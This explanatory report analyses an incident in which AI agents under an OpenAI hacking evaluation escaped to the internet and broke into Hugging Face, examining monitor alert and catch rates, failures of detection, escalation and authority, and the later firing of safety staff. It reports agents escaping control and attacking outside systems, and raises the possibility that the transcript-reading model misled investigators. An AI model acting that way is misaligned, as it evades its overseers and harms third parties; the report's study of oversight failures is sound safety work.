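At 0.1%, a few people could check every alert over several days. At 10%, they would fall far behind and probably start to dismiss alerts without looking closely. If they followed the 30-minute rule strictly instead, they would have to pause the tests repeatedly.

OpenAI's published alert figures for its internal coding agents don't fill this gap, because those agents were mostly writing software. In a hacking test, harmless agents also look for weaknesses and try to break into things, so they should be harder for a monitor to tell apart from dangerous ones. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This catch rate also means little without the number of harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

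Business Today reported that the replayed alert came soon after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. If the alert came only slightly more than 30 hours before the break-in, it came on the evening of 9 July. But according to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, nearly two days earlier. The monitor may have missed that earlier activity, or OpenAI may have counted only a later escape.

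Even an early page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff let the test continue. The 30-minute rule would make it harder to let a test continue, but it applies only to the most severe alerts. OpenAI's claim therefore also depends on the system giving the first alert that rating.

### Whether detection, escalation or authority failed

Accounts of the incident differ on what the main failure was. Forlini emphasises detection in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). She points out that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, and concludes that its monitoring was inadequate. Inadequate monitoring explains the period from 8 to 19 July well, but not the decision on 27 June, when an alarm had worked.

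Staff may also have had too much to watch. According to Reuters, as relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once on a system it didn't monitor by default, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked.

OpenAI accepts that both detection and escalation failed. Its summary lists the missing monitors and weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warning signs. OpenAI also writes there that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a clearer admission than the technical report's "could have". Axios reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

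The evidence about authority is less clear. In its report, OpenAI says on-call staff "advised" that the test need not stop, but it doesn't say who was responsible for the final decision or whether those staff could have stopped the test themselves. The company has promised clearer rules on this, which suggests that responsibility was unclear, but the on-call staff could have had full authority and still made the wrong judgement.

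A more serious criticism is that management chose speed over proper monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who e-mailed top executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the Times, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

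If this account is right, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and they decided not to. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the company should replace its management. But the e-mails concerned monitoring in general, and the quoted passage doesn't show that executives knew about the message board or the alarm of 27 June.

METR and Redwood didn't try to settle who was at fault. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. They therefore didn't assess how staff responded to the signs in May or the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and acknowledged that it might have made mistakes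 or misled them, since agents using the same model had joined the attack.

Each explanation fits a different part of the timeline. In May and June, people saw the danger, but the information didn't reach the leaders who approved the restart. On 27 June, staff also made a poor decision even though they had much of the relevant evidence. From 8 July until the alarm on 19 July, the main problem was detection. Better monitoring alone would have helped then, but it might have changed nothing in June.

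Escalation depends on staff being willing to report what they see. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the three also say their dismissal has had a chilling effect on former colleagues. If it has, the next team to notice something like the message board may be slower to report it.
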